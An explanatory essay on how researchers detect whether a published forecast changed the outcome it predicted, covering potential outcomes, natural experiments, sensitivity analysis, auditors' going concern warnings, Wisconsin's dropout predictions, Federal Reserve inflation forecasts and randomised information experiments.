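# How to detect whether a published forecast changed the outcome it predicted

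## What it means for a forecast to change an outcome

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts if people who read it act in ways that make that outcome more or less likely. Economists, sociologists, meteorologists and political scientists have tried to measure this effect. It is hard to measure because good forecasters tend to be right whether or not anyone acts on their forecasts.

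Auditors' warnings about failing companies are a useful first example. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's books. The PCAOB's *AS 2415*, a standard set by the US body that oversees auditors, requires an auditor with "substantial doubt" that a company can stay in business for a reasonable period to add a paragraph saying so to the audit report. Accountants call this a going concern opinion, and US securities rules require public companies to disclose it. The casino operator Bally's published such a warning in 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Bally’s Warns of Debt Covenant Breach Risk as It Seeks New Funds* (2026), the company said its accountants required the wording because it had not yet closed a financing of more than $500 million for a casino in the Bronx. Potential lenders could therefore read the warning before deciding whether to lend Bally's money.

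In *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?*, Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2021) describe how an auditor's warning that a company may fail might help cause the failure, because lenders may withdraw their lines of credit or charge more for them. A lawyer they quote adds stricter loan terms, credit-rating downgrades and the loss of customers to competitors. Auditors would object to calling the opinion a forecast, since under the PCAOB standard an auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", but lenders who treat it as a forecast will still act on it.

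### From publication to outcome

Several steps lie between the warning and a bankruptcy: the company publishes the warning, a lender reads it, comes to think failure more likely and cancels a credit line, and the company runs out of cash. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, writes the later steps as a sequence: X believes that Y is p; X therefore does b; because of that, Y becomes p. Publication and reading are separate events that come before that sequence, though it is easy to treat them as one.

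A forecast may be published weeks before many people read it. Impact BioMedical (2026) filed an annual report containing a going concern opinion on March 11 and announced the opinion separately on April 3. DSS (2026) filed on March 31 and made its announcement on May 8. The exchange that lists these two small companies requires the separate announcement, presumably because investors can miss a paragraph in an annual report. Both companies stressed that nothing in their accounts had changed. A researcher who dates the DSS opinion from the press release is more than five weeks late, but hardly anyone may have read it on the day it was filed.

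A study may measure any one link in the chain. A survey of lenders can show whether the warning changed their beliefs, loan records can show whether they acted, and court filings can show whether the company failed. Evidence for one link does not establish the next. Suppose 40% of lenders read a warning, a quarter of those readers change their minds, and a fifth of those who change their minds withdraw credit. Only 2% of all lenders then act on the warning, even though it had a substantial effect on its readers' beliefs.

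A forecast can sometimes change an outcome even when its initial effect is small. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Biggs explains that each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to believe the bank is insolvent, so even people who never heard the rumour join the queue. A small effect measured early in this process can therefore be a poor guide to the final outcome.

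### Targets, downstream outcomes and self-fulfilment

Merton contrasted his bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter. Weather is like the comet, since a hurricane forecast can lead people to evacuate but cannot change the storm's path. The path is the forecast's target, meaning the quantity or event it predicts. Deaths and evacuation costs are downstream outcomes, which are things other than the target that change because people acted on the forecast. An auditor's warning that a company may fail can affect both the target, which is the company's survival, and downstream outcomes. Even if the company survives, it may have paid a higher interest rate or lost customers because of the warning.

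Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, while publishing a self-defeating forecast makes it less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an everyday example of each in *Performative Prediction*. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers choose that road and make it busy.

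Merton's definition was narrower because he required the belief to be false at first. Later philosophers dropped that condition but disagreed about what should replace it. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) describes two of their proposals. Romanos requires that spreading the prediction be a cause of its turning out true or false. Kopec requires only that spreading it change the probability of the event. His condition suits social outcomes better because chance nearly always plays a part in them.

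Lowe thinks that even Kopec's version misses something, and illustrates this with a stylised experiment. A theory predicts that people will contribute nothing to a shared fund. Participants who hear the prediction contribute 20% of their resources, and those who do not hear it contribute about 50%. The prediction is false in both groups. Hearing it barely raises the chance that everyone gives nothing, but moves contributions about 30 percentage points closer to zero. Detecting this kind of effect therefore requires measuring how far the outcome moved as well as whether the forecast came true.

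### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

"More likely" needs a point of comparison, and statisticians supply one with the idea of potential outcomes. For a given company, let Y(published) be what happens if the warning appears and Y(not published) what happens if it does not. The influence of the warning is the difference:

influence = Y(published) − Y(not published)

Holland (1986) defined a causal effect this way in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, and gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. Once the warning is published, Y(not published) is a counterfactual, the outcome that would have occurred without publication.

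If failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, an auditor's warning has an influence of 0 on a company whose outcome would be the same with or without it. The influence is +1 for a company that fails only if the auditor warns. Some companies may survive only because of the warning, perhaps because it frightens their managers into raising money, and for them the influence is −1. A researcher who sees a warned company go bankrupt cannot tell whether it would have failed without the warning.

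Papakostas and colleagues assume that the −1 group is empty, which they call plausible. It is probably close to empty, but some cases raise doubts. According to Reuters' *Sable Offshore Hits Record Low Amidst Ongoing Sales Disruptions*, the oil producer Sable issued a going concern warning in March, and the doubts about its survival eased after it completed a refinancing in July. The sequence of events cannot show whether the warning hastened the refinancing.

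Holland described two ways around the problem. The statistical way estimates an average over many cases instead of the influence in a single case. If 30 of 100 warned companies fail, and 24 of them would have failed without a warning, the average influence is 6 percentage points. (Papakostas and colleagues mostly report the ratio instead, here 30/24, or 1.25.) The 30 failures can be counted, but the 24 must be estimated from companies that were not warned, so the result depends on whether those companies are comparable to the warned ones.

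The other way, which Holland called the scientific solution, is to assume that a case would have stayed as it was. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumption is much less reasonable for an economy than for a lamp. That weakness matters when a forecast concerns a single event, such as one country's next recession, because there is no population of similar cases to average over.

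### Three different comparisons

Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Research on forecasts uses three different alternatives for this comparison, and the effect of the same forecast can depend on which one researchers choose.

We can compare publishing a forecast with publishing nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani drew this contrast in 1954, when they distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which may. But publishing nothing can also convey information. The US Center for Audit Quality's *going concern management and auditor responsibilities* repeats the official position that readers should not take the absence of a warning as an assurance that a company will survive. Readers who know that auditors must flag weak companies may still find the absence of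 a warning reassuring.

One forecast can also be compared with another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the outcome y as a function of the published forecast ŷ, y = R(ŷ), so the effect of publishing a rather than b is R(a) − R(b). Suppose traffic on a road is 80% of capacity when the forecast is 0% and falls linearly to 20% when the forecast is 100%. A forecast of 30% then produces traffic of 62%, while a forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%, so a forecast can be perfectly accurate and still have changed the outcome a lot. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true when published if R is continuous and the outcome stays within fixed limits.

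A researcher can also compare people who read a forecast with people who did not. This comparison is often the easiest to arrange, but it can be badly misleading about the effect of publication. In a bank run like the one Merton describes, depositors who hear the rumour early withdraw their money, while those who never hear it lose theirs. Comparing the two groups makes the rumour look beneficial, even though it destroyed a sound bank that would have survived without it.

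### How researchers estimate the missing outcome

Random assignment is the cleanest method. A researcher randomly chooses who sees a forecast, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and uses the outcomes of those who did not see it to estimate what would have happened without it. Biggs warns that beliefs are hard to manipulate in experiments because participants expect tricks. In one caffeine experiment, a third of those told that they had received a placebo believed they had received caffeine. He therefore treats experimental results as a lower bound on the effect of belief. That seems right for belief itself, but an experiment may overstate the effect of publication, because it ensures that participants read the forecast, whereas many people may never read a published one.

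Researchers can't randomly assign auditors' warnings to companies, so they look for natural experiments, which the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) defines as real-life situations that resemble randomised experiments. In these natural experiments, a rule, a policy change or an accident determines who gets the forecast, for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

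Difference-in-differences uses two groups and two dates. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger used it when New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, comparing the change in fast-food employment on each side of the border. An invented case with forecasts would be a county whose newspaper starts printing flood forecasts, next to a county whose newspaper does not. The numbers are flood-insurance policies per 10,000 households:

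| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with forecasts | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| County without | 180 | 210 | +30 |

The estimated influence is 60 − 30 = 30 policies. This depends on the assumption that both counties would have seen the same rise of 30 if neither newspaper had printed anything.

An instrument is a source of variation that changes who receives or believes a forecast and affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a transmitter fault cuts the share of people who hear a storm forecast from 60% to 40%, and evacuation falls from 30% to 26%. Dividing the 4-point drop in evacuation by the 20-point drop in hearing the forecast gives 0.2, so hearing it raised the chance of leaving by 20 percentage points among people who would hear it only if the transmitter worked. The estimate does not cover people who would have heard the forecast anyway. If the storm itself knocked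 out the transmitter, the instrument is invalid, because the storm may also have affected evacuation directly. Papakostas and colleagues doubt that a valid instrument exists for going concern opinions, because companies choose their own auditors.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just below a cutoff with cases just above it. In Quartz's *Unintended experiments win three Americans the 2021 Economics Nobel* (2021), the economist Eva Mörk suggests studying pandemic school closures by comparing children born on December 31 with children born on January 1, who are almost the same age but started school a year apart. Similarly, if an agency issued a warning whenever its risk score reached 70, a researcher could compare places that scored 69 with places that scored 70. The comparison fails if officials can adjust a score to move it across the cutoff.

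An event study compares prices or behaviour around an announcement with those on an ordinary day, usually after subtracting the overall market's movement. Sable's shares fell 60.5% on the Monday after the company issued a later warning that it might not be able to continue as a going concern. The company had also disclosed that its main buyer was cutting purchases, so the fall cannot be used to measure the warning's effect alone.

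Researchers can study a single case through process tracing, which means checking documents, timing and testimony against rival explanations. Testimony can mislead because people sometimes cite beliefs that did not motivate their actions. Merton argued that white Americans denied black Americans schooling because they thought them less intelligent. Biggs suspects that this belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear, and asks whether changing the belief alone would have changed the behaviour. When an official cites a forecast to defend a policy, a researcher can likewise ask whether changing the forecast alone would have changed the policy.

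Most of these methods produce an estimate that could be due to chance, and the usual check is a test of statistical significance. Suppose 500 people see a flood forecast and 500 do not, and 62% of the first group buy insurance against 54% of the second. If the forecast had no influence, chance differences between the groups would still produce a gap of at least 8 points in about one in a hundred such experiments. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that probability is below one in twenty. With only 50 people in each group, chance would produce the same gap about two times in five, so the result would not be significant. The forecast could have the same influence in both experiments, but the smaller one has too few people to distinguish that influence from chance.

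## Separating a forecast's influence from its information

Good forecasters usually know something about the causes of the outcome they predict, so their forecasts would correlate with the outcome even if nobody acted on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: "learning" how things would have turned out anyway, and "steering" events towards the forecast. A record of accurate forecasts is not enough to tell the two apart.

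An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Of 1,000 firms, 100 are in distress that does not show in their public accounts, and 30% of them will fail within a year. The other 900 are healthy, and 2% of them will fail. An auditor who has read the firms' internal documents flags 80 of the distressed firms and 20 of the healthy ones. Nobody reads the warnings, so they have no effect on which firms fail.

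| | Firms | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 24 + 0.4 = 24.4 | 24.4% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 6 + 17.6 = 23.6 | 2.6% |

Flagged firms fail about nine times as often as the rest, although the warnings had no effect. Distress confounds the comparison because it leads to both warnings and failures. A researcher who could observe distress would find that 30% of distressed firms and 2% of healthy firms fail, whether or not they were flagged.

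Observing only part of the distress helps little. Suppose the public accounts reveal it at 50 of the 100 distressed firms, and the researcher sets those firms aside. If the auditor was equally good at spotting distress whether or not the accounts revealed it, the remaining 950 firms include 60 flagged ones (40 distressed, 20 healthy), which fail at 20.7%. The other 890 fail at 2.3%, so flagged firms are still about nine times as likely to fail.

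### Do auditors' warnings cause bankruptcies?

Papakostas and colleagues faced this problem when they studied auditors' going concern warnings (*Annals of Applied Statistics*, 2023). They assembled 20,773 annual records of US public companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors issued 1,535 warnings, and 522 companies filed for bankruptcy within a year, 282 of them after a warning. So 18.4% of warned companies went bankrupt, against 1.2% of the others. The researchers could adjust for public facts such as size, debt, cash, share price and credit rating, but they could not observe what auditors learn from confidential documents and time spent inside the company.

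They therefore ran a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating an estimate under different assumptions about whatever the researcher cannot observe. A number u stands for the auditor's private information about a company. Zero means that the auditor knows nothing beyond the public record, and a positive number means bad news. Bad news raises the chance of a warning and the chance of bankruptcy together:

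P(warning) = Φ(g + u)

P(bankruptcy, if warned) = Φ(b₁ + u)

P(bankruptcy, if not warned) = Φ(b₀ + u)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and g, b₁ and b₀ depend on the company's public characteristics. The warning has influence if b₁ exceeds b₀. For companies of a given kind, a machine-learning model estimates how often a warning precedes bankruptcy, how often one precedes survival, and how often bankruptcy comes without a warning. The researcher can solve for g, b₁ and b₀ from these three frequencies, but only after assuming how u varies across companies. The records contain no information about how u varies, so Papakostas and colleagues tried several assumptions.

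The table gives four of them. The second column applies each assumption to a company whose public record implies a 2.3% risk of bankruptcy and about which the auditor has bad news of typical size (one standard deviation). The 95% interval is the range that probably contains the ratio if the assumption is right.

| Spread of private information | Bad news raises a 2.3% risk to | Risk with a warning ÷ risk without (95% interval) | Average rise in risk |
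|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 111 (40 to 279) | 10.0 points |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 34 (12 to 92) | 4.1 points |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 4.1 (1.8 to 9.8) | 0.7 points |
| 1.05, skewed towards bad news | 17.1% | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.5) | 0.3 points |

The estimated influence falls from very large to slight as the auditor is assumed to know more. Papakostas and colleagues conclude that warnings caused at least some bankruptcies, because private information would have to be "extreme" to rule this out. But a spread of 1.0 may not be extreme. An auditor may know that talks with a lender are collapsing, which could easily raise a 2% risk to 16%. In the researchers' own simulations, assuming a third of the correct variance in private information produced an estimated ratio of 3.55 when the true ratio was 1.79.

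Their assumption that warnings never rescue a company makes the average rise in risk equal to the share of companies that would go bankrupt because of a warning. In simulations where the assumption was true, imposing it raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.83 to 0.88. But it also requires every company's ratio to be at least 1, so the average ratio and its interval lie above 1 almost automatically. The intervals in the table are therefore not evidence that warnings have any influence.

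Very safe companies also inflate the average ratio. With a spread of 0.5, a warning would have raised Apple's risk in 2001 from about 0.1% to 2.4%. But its average ratio is 247, because some of the simulated estimates in that average involve dividing by a risk close to zero. Blockbuster, which did receive a warning in 2009, has a ratio of about 4.

Papakostas and colleagues compare their method with a bivariate probit, an older model in which private information follows a normal curve and public characteristics enter linearly. Those assumptions allow the model to estimate the correlation between the unexplained parts of warnings and bankruptcies, which it puts at 0.42. Under the formula in the paper's derivation, this correlation corresponds to a spread of about 0.85, although the preprint's comparison uses 0.49. A spread of 0.85 would put the ratio between 4 and 34. The probit also estimated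 that warnings would protect some companies. The researchers consider this unreasonable, but their objection assumes that warnings cannot rescue companies.

Their other comparison is with E-values. An E-value is the strength that a hidden factor would need, in its links to both the warning and the bankruptcy, to explain away an observed ratio R:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

In the invented example, R is 9.3 and E is about 18. A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were 18 times as common among flagged firms and multiplied the risk of failure by 18, or if one of those numbers were higher and the other lower. Distress in the example is comparably strong, since it is 36 times as common among flagged firms and multiplies their risk by 15. Auditors look for factors like that as part of their job, so a large E-value is less reassuring here than it would be elsewhere.

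The most suggestive result is that the estimated rise in risk was largest for companies with heavy debts and a credit rating, which fits the idea that warnings do harm through loan terms and downgrades. But the auditor's private knowledge of a company's lenders also matters most when the company has heavy debts, so the result could reflect that knowledge instead.

### When every input is on record

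Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that seeing everything the forecaster saw is not, in general, enough to separate a forecast's influence from its information. They consider a computer model that calculates each prediction from a person's recorded features, and a researcher who has all the features, predictions and outcomes.

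Suppose a bank calculates a risk score ŷ from a borrower's debt x by the rule ŷ = 2x, and charges more interest when the score is higher. Its losses turn out to be 10x. Debt may cause all of the losses (10x + 0ŷ), the score may cause all of them through the interest rate (0x + 5ŷ), or each may contribute (4x + 3ŷ). All three explanations fit every record perfectly, but if the bank switched to the rule ŷ = x, losses would be 10x under the first, 5x under the second and 7x under the third. Records from more borrowers would not show which explanation is right, because borrowers with the same debt always receive the same score.

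Adding random noise to borrowers' scores makes it possible to separate the scores' influence from their information. Some organisations already add such noise to protect personal data. Borrowers with equal debts then receive different scores, and any systematic difference in their losses must come from the scores. If the noise never exceeds 5 points, though, the records support conclusions only about changes of up to 5 points. Lenders also have legal reasons not to set interest rates at random.

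Randomness elsewhere in the process can serve the same purpose. If the score affects borrowers only through the decision to lend, the bank could choose at random which applicants with middling scores get loans. Measurement error can also help. If a college predicts students' grades from an admissions test, two equally able students can receive different predictions because one had a bad day. Researchers can use that difference if they know how the test's errors are distributed.

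Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that a researcher can use a complicated prediction rule to measure the effect of its predictions. Let the bank's rule be ŷ = x + x², where x is debt and ŷ is the score, and let losses be 4x + 3ŷ, which equals 7x + 3x². If debt's direct effect on losses is linear, the x² term must come from the score, so the score's coefficient is 3 and debt's is 7 − 3 = 4. The method fails if debt's direct effect is curved, because the researcher would attribute that curve to the score. I would trust this condition least, since it relies on an assumption about the shape of debt's effect to make up for the lack of independent variation in the score.

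Finally, when a prediction takes only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", a researcher can use a regression discontinuity design to compare people just above and just below the cutoff between them. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, the researcher must assume that the label has the same effect on everyone.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department created a cutoff of this kind when it began predicting which pupils would finish high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils who received predictions in eighth grade, at around age 13. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school to calculate a probability of graduating on time, with a margin of about 0.03 on either side. It labelled pupils "high risk" if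 the whole range lay below 0.785, "low risk" if the whole range lay above it, and "moderate risk" if the range straddled the cutoff.

About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The department intended the label to help, and advised schools to help high-risk pupils first. A successful warning would be self-defeating, because more of the pupils it flagged would graduate on time. Confounding would hide this benefit and might make the label look harmful, whereas in the bankruptcy study it exaggerates the harm.

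Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils whose ranges ended within 0.01 of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. The 95% confidence intervals come from a method whose intervals contain the true effect in 95% of repeated samples.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cutoff | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
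| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, roughly equal to the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Of the 215,000 pupils, fewer than 2,000 were close enough to the cutoff to inform the larger estimate. It would have taken about twice as many for the interval around the same estimate to exclude zero.

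The comparison also doesn't measure the influence of the whole system, because pupils on both sides of the cutoff had predictions and schools could see that their scores were almost identical. If counsellors gave high-risk pupils time they would otherwise have given to moderate-risk pupils, the gap would overstate the benefit to pupils as a whole. It is hard to find out what counsellors did. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded how schools responded.

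### Traces of influence in forecast errors

Researchers can examine a national inflation forecast's errors over time, although there is no cutoff or group of similar cases to use. Federal Reserve staff prepare inflation forecasts for the committee that sets US interest rates, in a document long known as the Greenbook. If the committee raises rates because the staff predict high inflation, inflation may be lower than it would have been otherwise.

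In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024) examined the staff's year-ahead inflation forecasts over ten-year windows between 1974 and 2016. The forecasts were too high on average in some periods and too low in others. The researchers also estimated how much higher actual inflation was, on average, when the forecast was one point higher. In textbook theory, this slope is 1 for good forecasts. It was near 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again by the end of the 1990s, but it had turned negative by the mid-2000s and was later indistinguishable from zero.

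Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that a rational forecaster who minds errors in both directions equally may produce biased forecasts if the forecasts influence policy and the policy response is uncertain. Economists have usually taken such bias as a sign that forecasters are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than in the other.

Suppose, for example, that inflation will be 3 points above target if the committee does nothing. The staff think the committee is equally likely to ignore their forecast or to cut inflation by the full amount forecast. If they forecast 2 points, inflation will be either 3 or 1 points above target, so the forecast is right on average and its mean squared error is 1. If they forecast 1.8, inflation will be either 3 or 1.2 points above target. This forecast is 0.3 points too low on average, but its mean squared error is only 0.9 because a lower forecast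 makes the committee's response less variable. In the researchers' full model, where the committee uses the forecast to infer the state of the economy, the slope can also be near zero or negative.

Inferring influence from biased errors is risky. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu say that other factors could have contributed to the Greenbook pattern, and a committee responding to its own reading of the economy might produce a similar pattern without relying on the staff forecast. Unbiased errors don't rule out influence, because a forecast can change the outcome and still be exactly right, like the forecast of 50% traffic.

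Influence also affects how certain researchers can be about their estimates. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations that repeatedly refit a prediction rule to data that the previous version helped to produce. An ordinary confidence interval is calculated as if the source of the data were fixed, but here a chance error in one round changes people's behaviour and so affects the next round's data. The paper gives a formula that adds up the errors carried over from earlier rounds. For example, if each round has a sampling variance of 1 and half of any error carries over to the next round, the total variance rises to 1.25 in the second round and eventually to about 1.33. The correct interval is then about 15% wider than the ordinary one. If 80% of each error carries over, it is eventually about 67% wider.

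To use the formula, researchers must know how strongly people respond to a change in the rule, which they cannot learn from records collected under a single rule. Li and colleagues propose running slightly altered versions of the rule alongside the main one, as a company might charge slightly different prices in different markets.

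## Showing forecasts to people and firms at random

In an information provision experiment, researchers randomly choose which people or firms read a forecast, or which of several forecasts they read. This can create the variation in who sees a forecast that ordinary records lack. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys how economists have used the method and recommends ways to run it.

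The researcher first asks participants what they expect, which gives each person's prior. A randomly chosen group then reads a forecast, and everyone answers the question again, which gives the posterior. Finally, the researcher measures what participants plan to do or, better, what they actually do. If the forecast did not change behaviour, an experiment with all these steps can show whether readers did not believe it or believed it and carried on as before.

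A simple formula describes how far a forecast moves a belief:

posterior = prior + w(signal − prior)

The signal is the forecast, and w is the weight the reader gives it. Suppose a woman expects inflation of 5%, reads a forecast of 2%, and then says she expects 3.8%. She has moved 1.2 of the 3 percentage points between her prior and the forecast, so w = 1.2/3 = 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had adopted it.

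In the standard theory of learning, w is smaller when the prior is firmer. If her prior carries the weight of 30 past observations and she gives the forecast the weight of 20 more, then w = 20/(30 + 20) = 0.4, as before. Someone who has thought hard about inflation should therefore revise her expectation less than someone who was guessing.

How the researcher asks about beliefs also matters. Two people who both call the risk of a recession "high" may mean 20% and 70%. Asking for a number avoids this problem, but Haaland and colleagues point out that a single number doesn't show how sure a person is, and that people may report either their average expectation or the outcome they think most likely. A researcher can ask for the probability of each possible outcome instead, although many people find probabilities difficult.

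### Recession forecasts and American workers

In *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, Roth and Wohlfart (2020) used real professional forecasts. In the summer of 2017, they asked 1,124 full-time workers in the United States how likely it was that the country's output would fall in the fourth quarter. The median answer was 40%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia had recently asked professional forecasters the same question, and their median answer was 15%.

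The professionals disagreed so much that the experiment could use two real forecasts that were far apart. One randomly chosen group of workers read that the chance was 35%, the forecast of the most pessimistic professional, and the other group read that it was 5%, the forecast of one of the most optimistic. Each worker saw the forecast on a chart beside their own earlier answer.

When the workers answered the question again about ten minutes later, the two groups were about 10 points apart. Their priors had been the same on average, so the gap under the formula is w(35 − 5) = 30w, and w is about one third. A worker who started at 40% and gave the forecast that weight would end at about 38% after reading the pessimist and 28% after reading the optimist, so either forecast would have reassured her. The experiment therefore measures the influence of one forecast relative to another, and cannot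 show what she would have thought if she had read neither.

The weight people gave the forecast varied a lot around the average. The answer stayed the same for 11.5% of those who read the optimistic forecast and 19.5% of those who read the pessimistic one. Some people overshot the forecast or moved away from it. College graduates who were less sure of their first answer changed it more, as the theory predicts, but confidence made no difference among people without a degree.

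The random draw also serves as an instrument for belief. People who expect a recession tend to worry about their own jobs, but the worry may come first. Roth and Wohlfart found that people who had been unemployed in the past were more pessimistic about the economy. Because the draw is unrelated to anyone's job history, dividing the difference between the groups' answers to another question by the 10-point difference in their beliefs gives the effect of the belief per percentage point. The table scales the results to a 10-point rise in the perceived chance of a recession.

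| Outcome | Effect of a 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| Perceived chance that national unemployment will rise | +9.0 points |
| Perceived chance that local unemployment will rise | +5.4 points |
| Perceived chance of becoming unemployed oneself | +1.1 points |
| Planned growth in spending on food and leisure | −0.13 standard deviations |
| Chance of buying shares in the next two weeks | −5 points |
| Reported growth in actual spending | No clear effect |
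| Purchases of durable goods | No clear effect |

The effect on workers' fears for their own jobs is fairly realistic. It implies that being certain of a recession would raise workers' perceived risk of unemployment by about 11 percentage points, while the rate of job loss rose by 7 points in the recession of 2007–09. The effect seemed to be concentrated among people whose jobs were more at risk, such as those who had been unemployed before or lived in counties with high unemployment. That suggests workers thought about what a recession would mean for them, though the evidence for these differences is fairly weak.

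The results on behaviour are less certain. Workers who became more pessimistic planned to spend less, but their reported spending two weeks later did not fall and may have risen. Roth and Wohlfart call the effect on share purchases "surprisingly large", since households rarely adjust their investments. It is based on 54 people who bought shares after reading the optimistic forecast and 41 who bought them after reading the pessimistic one, out of 737 who answered the second survey. Without adjustments for age, income and other characteristics, chance alone would produce a gap of about that size roughly one time in nine.

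### Ways these experiments can mislead

The draw may fail as an instrument because a forecast can change several beliefs at once. Someone who reads that a recession is likely may also change her mind about share prices or interest rates. Haaland and colleagues call this cross-learning, and cite an experiment in which information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth. Dividing the difference in behaviour between the two groups by the change in one belief then attributes the effects of several beliefs to that one. The difference itself remains valid, and is often the more useful number for finding out what a forecast did.

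That difference depends on what the comparison group reads. If the comparison group reads nothing, the experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of publishing a forecast at all. But the forecast may affect its readers by making them think about recessions, whatever number it contains. Readers' changes may also cancel out. After a forecast of 15%, a person who had said 5% should raise their estimate and a person who had said 25% should lower theirs, so the average could stay the same even though both believed the forecast. Giving each group a different forecast avoids these problems, provided the researcher can find two truthful forecasts that disagree.

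Seeing a number can change people's answers without persuading them of anything. Someone who has just read "35%" may give a higher estimate for the next percentage she is asked about, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Researchers check for it by showing some participants an irrelevant number, asking some questions in words rather than numbers, or asking again weeks later.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. To test how much this matters, some researchers have told participants which answer they expect, and Haaland and colleagues report that answers changed only moderately. Researchers can also reduce the problem by using a second survey that appears to come from a different study, with its own consent form and some unrelated questions at the start. Records of house sales, card spending or share trading are better still, because people have little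 reason to make these transactions to please a researcher.

A forecast's effect on beliefs also fades. In Roth and Wohlfart's second survey, two weeks after the first, the weight on the forecast had fallen to about 40% of its original size, leaving about 4 of the original 10 points between the groups. Some workers may have forgotten the forecast, and others may have learned something newer, since 65% said they had followed economic news in the meantime. The remaining gap was too small for the draw to work well as an instrument, so for the second survey they reported only the plain differences between the groups' expectations.

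Most follow-up surveys take place one to eight weeks after the experiment, according to Haaland and colleagues. This is a serious limitation for studying forecasts about the distant future, which might influence a choice of career or a long-term investment. People who read about such a forecast in the news may see it, or similar ones, many times, while participants in an experiment usually see it once.

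### Inflation information and Italian firms

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2020), in *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions*, used a survey of Italian firms in which a randomly chosen set of firms repeatedly received information about inflation while other firms received none. The information was the recent inflation rate or, according to an earlier version of the paper, the European Central Bank's inflation target. Neither is quite a forecast, because the recent rate describes the past and the target is what the bank aims for, but a firm can use either to predict inflation.

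Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices, sought more credit and cut their employment and capital. The effect on prices is partly self-fulfilling, because inflation is the average rise in prices and these firms set some of them. When the central bank had no room to cut interest rates further, however, Coibion and colleagues found that these firms raised prices by more and no longer cut employment. An effect measured in one period may therefore not hold in another, even when the firms and the information are similar.

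*Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*, a later paper by Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, matched the same kind of experiment to detailed credit records. It found that firms with higher inflation expectations paid higher interest rates on average but did not change their overall demand for loans. This differs from the earlier finding on credit, which is a reason to be careful with any single result about what firms do after reading a number.

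### Dates for the arrival of AI

Expert forecasts about AI can differ by decades. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used this disagreement in an experiment with 2,440 US adults, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises. Three randomly chosen groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses from 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the survey took place in March 2024 and that the text described experts who thought machines could replace workers ranging from software engineers to teachers and nurses.

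This experiment directly tested the effect of a forecast's date, and the date made little difference. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs than later dates did. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but about the same policy preferences.

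When the researchers looked at each date separately, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. This does not establish that 2060 and 2026 had different effects, because the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that readers may have found 2060 more credible than a claim that AI was about to arrive. That is plausible, since in March 2024 a date of 2026 left less than three years for machines to replace teachers and nurses. Haaland and colleagues warn more generally that people may distrust a forecast that is too far from what they already believe.

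The formula helps explain the weak response to the dates. UC Merced reports that the forecasts did not meaningfully change participants' views on when job losses would occur. Suppose a reader expects automation in 2045 and gives the forecast a weight of 0.1. She would say about 2043 after reading the 2026 forecast and about 2046 after reading the 2060 one. The 34-year gap between the forecasts shrinks to 3.4 years between the resulting beliefs, which is probably too small a difference to change her mind about a basic income.

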